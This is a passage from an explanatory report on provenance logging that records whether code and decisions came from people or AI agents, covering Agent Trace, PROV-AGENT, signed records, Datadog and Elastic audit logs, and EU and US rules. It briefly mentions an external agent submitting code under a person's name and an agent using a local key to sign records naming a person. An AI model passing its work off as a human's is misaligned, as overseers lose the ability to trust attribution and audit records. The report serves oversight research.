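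Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed open format for recording whether code came from a person or an AI. Each record lists ranges of lines and can label their source as "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. To find the source of line 50, a program uses "blame" to find the commit that last changed the line, looks up the record for that commit and finds the range that contains line 50.

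The lookup fails if someone squashes the commits and no tool updates the record. Cursor leaves this problem, and the choice of where to store the records, to the tools that use the format. A record can include a hash, a short code computed from the text, which helps a program find lines that have moved, but changing a single character in those lines changes the hash.

The open-source tool agentdiff uses this format but gives each record its own permanent ID. The commit ID is only extra information, so a squash doesn't change the record's ID. A program still needs some way to match the record to the new commit.

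Agent Trace is at an early stage. A strict checker would reject Cursor's own example of a "minimal valid" record, because its version number has three parts and the rules allow two. In April 2026, Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams and rated the format "Assess".

Even a complete Agent Trace record has no standard field for who asked for the work or who approved it. Commit trailers, the labelled lines at the end of a commit message, could record both. Git accepts any label, so a project could require "Requested-by" and "Approved-by" lines instead of using "Co-authored-by" for everything. Trailers stay with the commit when someone copies the repository, but they prove little on their own because anyone can type any name into one.

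### Connecting the steps

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes how people and software produced something. It has three basic classes: entities (such as a file), activities (such as writing or merging it) and agents (people or software). In the Gastown case, the code is an entity, and writing and merging it are two activities. Claude Code is responsible for the writing and a maintainer for the merging, so the record can name a different agent for each.

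*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate class for AI agents and links each tool use to the model calls behind it. It records the prompt, response, model name and settings for each call. The paper demonstrates the system on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model chooses the control settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, and an engineer who finds a bad layer can use these records to trace the problem back through earlier choices to the prompt or sensor reading where it began.

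The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The software stored only an ID and a name for each agent, although the model allows more information.

*PROV-AGENT* can show which information led to a model's choice, but it doesn't record how a person judged the result. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) finds that tools for recording how AI agents work typically track model calls and agents' actions but leave out the user's assessment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that basic PROV can record that an agent used a document to produce a claim, but can't directly express whether the document supports or contradicts the claim.

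A developer could extend PROV to include the page a reviewer saw, how long it was open and what they changed. This would fill in the "what the person saw" field fairly well, though an open page doesn't prove that anyone read it. PROV also relies on the software that writes the record. If that software names kody-w as the agent responsible for writing the code, the record will be wrong even if it is well organised.

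### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. agentdiff signs its records of the agent, the model, the affected lines and part of the prompt. The signature can't show that the record was true when the tool created it. If the key is on a laptop where an agent can use it, the agent may be able to sign a record that names a person.

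Content Credentials, a standard used mostly for images and video, work similarly. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement about how the file was made or edited. Anyone who trusts the signer can check the statement, but the picture can lose it when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the metadata.

A labelling system could also store a signed record of each preference judgement, covering the prompt, both replies, the choice and its source. The source would still be only as reliable as the system that reported it. A labelling website might record that someone clicked A in its interface, but not that they had asked a chatbot first.

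### Two systems in use

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, distinguishes people's actions from those of its own AI agents in its audit log. According to its *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, when one of these agents acts for a user, the "usr" fields describe the agent and the "delegator" fields describe the person. A "mode" field is "interactive" if a user was present and approved the action, and "autonomous" if the system triggered it with no user involved. Searching for a person's ID in the "usr" field therefore returns only what that person did directly.

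GitHub's format for agent events does the opposite and puts the person in the "user" field. Each log is correct on its own, but if a company combined them and kept only the user column, the resulting dataset would be wrong because it would credit people with their agents' work on GitHub but not on Datadog.

Datadog also doesn't yet add the new fields to actions from a small chat panel in its product or from agents that customers create with its agent-building tool. Actions by other companies' agents look like ordinary use of an access key. An analyst who treats every event without a "mode" field as human would wrongly attribute all of these actions to people.

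Elastic, a search and security software company, recorded what agents did on its developers' machines. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a 280-line script that Cursor runs whenever its agent acts, for example by editing a file or running a command. In about two months after a rollout in May, the script logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. The agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands.

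Each log entry records the user and the agent in separate fields, along with the model, the session and details such as the command or file. Elastic's security team can therefore tell a command the agent ran from one the developer typed, even though both came from the same account. Ordinary security software on the laptop couldn't make that distinction.

The log doesn't show who approved an action. Cursor pauses before some actions and waits for a script to reply "allow", "deny" or "ask". Elastic's script always replies "allow", because the company wanted to observe the agents without slowing them down. If another system stored these replies as approvals, it could record many approvals that no person gave.

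Elastic also had trouble collecting the data at first. Cursor silently ignored the script if its file path contained a space, and it didn't load the new settings until it was restarted. The management system reported that the software was installed while no events arrived. Developers with administrator rights can still turn the script off. Anyone who assumed that work without an agent entry was human would credit people with everything their agents did during these gaps.

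Both accounts come from the companies that built the systems. They are good evidence of which fields the logs contain, but neither company has published a test of how often the entries are correct.

### Why tags go missing or mislead

Many dataset builders will receive copies of records with some tags missing. The resulting damage depends on whether the original system tagged only agents' actions or people's too.

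Suppose people decided to keep 600 edits and agents decided to keep 400. If the system tags only the agents' decisions and an export loses a quarter of the tags, 100 agent decisions will look human. The "human" group will contain 700 records, 14% of them mislabeled. If the system tags everyone's decisions and the export loses a quarter of the tags, the developer gets 450 records marked human, 300 marked agent and 250 marked unknown. The developer loses 150 usable human records, but all 450 records marked human are correct.

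Tagging people's decisions makes missing tags much less harmful, but a "human" tag needs evidence behind it, such as an approval on a separate device. If the system adds the tag whenever it detects no agent, it will still record undetected agent actions as human decisions.

Shared work is hard to describe even with a complete set of tags. In Agent Trace, "mixed" covers both a model's draft that a person edited and a person's draft that a model edited. Line-level tags can record that an agent wrote 100 lines and a developer rewrote ten of them, but not that the developer chose the design or that the agent suggested the ten changes. A yes-or-no tag would record even less, and people would have to agree on how much help from a model counts as "AI".

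Companies can also create incentives to tag work incorrectly. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes a Cursor dashboard that shows teams what share of their committed lines came from AI. Developers have a reason to remove the tags if managers value AI-written lines less, and to tag their own work as AI-written if managers have ordered everyone to use AI. Companies can have similar reasons to leave agents unlabelled, as Perplexity did with its shopping assistant on Amazon.

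Automatic tagging helps when people forget to add tags, and disclosure rates in open source seem to depend heavily on default settings. But people may still have an incentive to switch the tags off. An employer could reduce that incentive by promising not to use the tags in performance reviews, though staff would have to believe the promise.

### When the record becomes surveillance

Elastic's 13 million events average about 14,000 per user over two months, or around 240 a day. One action can produce several events, but this is still a very detailed record of someone's working day. Also recording how long people looked at each approval would make the log more useful for studying oversight, but it would make the monitoring more unpleasant to work under.

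To limit the intrusion, Elastic doesn't collect prompts, model responses or file contents, and only a small team has full access to the log. Before the main rollout, it published an internal page explaining what it collected and why. According to Elastic, employees asked about unusual cases but didn't object to the basic idea.

A log that leaves out prompts often loses the best evidence of what the person asked for. Elastic can see that an agent deleted a file, but not whether the developer told it to. A company could keep prompts separately for a short time and open them only during an investigation. It could also store a brief label, such as "the user asked for this action" or "the agent chose it", though it would have to trust whoever or whatever assigned it.

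How much personal data a log needs depends on its purpose. Someone training a reward model needs to know whether a person or a model made a choice, but not the person's name. A pseudonym, such as a random number for each annotator, would still let the developer compare annotators or remove one person's records. Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little personal data as possible in tokens and mention pseudonyms as one way to do this. An earlier version of the draft that Prasad and colleagues published through the IETF, an internet standards body, describes its options as different trade-offs between auditability and privacy.

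An employer could measure how carefully people review agents' work by studying a random sample of approvals instead of recording everyone all the time. It could publish only the average for the whole company, which would show roughly how much an approval means but not whether a particular approval was careful.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules contains a general requirement to record whether a person or an AI made a decision. The European Union's AI Act has the most specific logging duties. It requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Companies that supply or use these systems must usually keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't list the fields the logs must contain.

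Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has stricter rules. The log must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. In most cases, at least two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This log comes closest to recording who decided, but it doesn't record how carefully those people checked.

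The duties aren't in force yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's high-risk category probably excludes ordinary coding agents but includes systems that evaluate employees' performance, so an employer that used such an evaluation system would have to keep its logs. But keeping the logs wouldn't correct errors in the commit history that the system reads. If the history credits an employee with an agent's work, the logs could accurately show how the system reached a conclusion from false information.

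In the United States, federal work on agent identity has so far produced questions and voluntary advice. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how organisations can keep tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and link those actions to human authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans to turn the project into practical guidance, which organisations would not be legally required to follow.

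PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the US government also had no unified way to establish the identity of its own agents. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommended collecting and keeping evidence when an AI agent acts outside its instructions. The advice is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

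Linking an agent's action to human authorisation would show who permitted the action, but the log would still need a separate field for who chose it. NIST's project also starts with agents inside companies and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The agent that sent code to Gastown's maintainers under kody-w's name was external to them.
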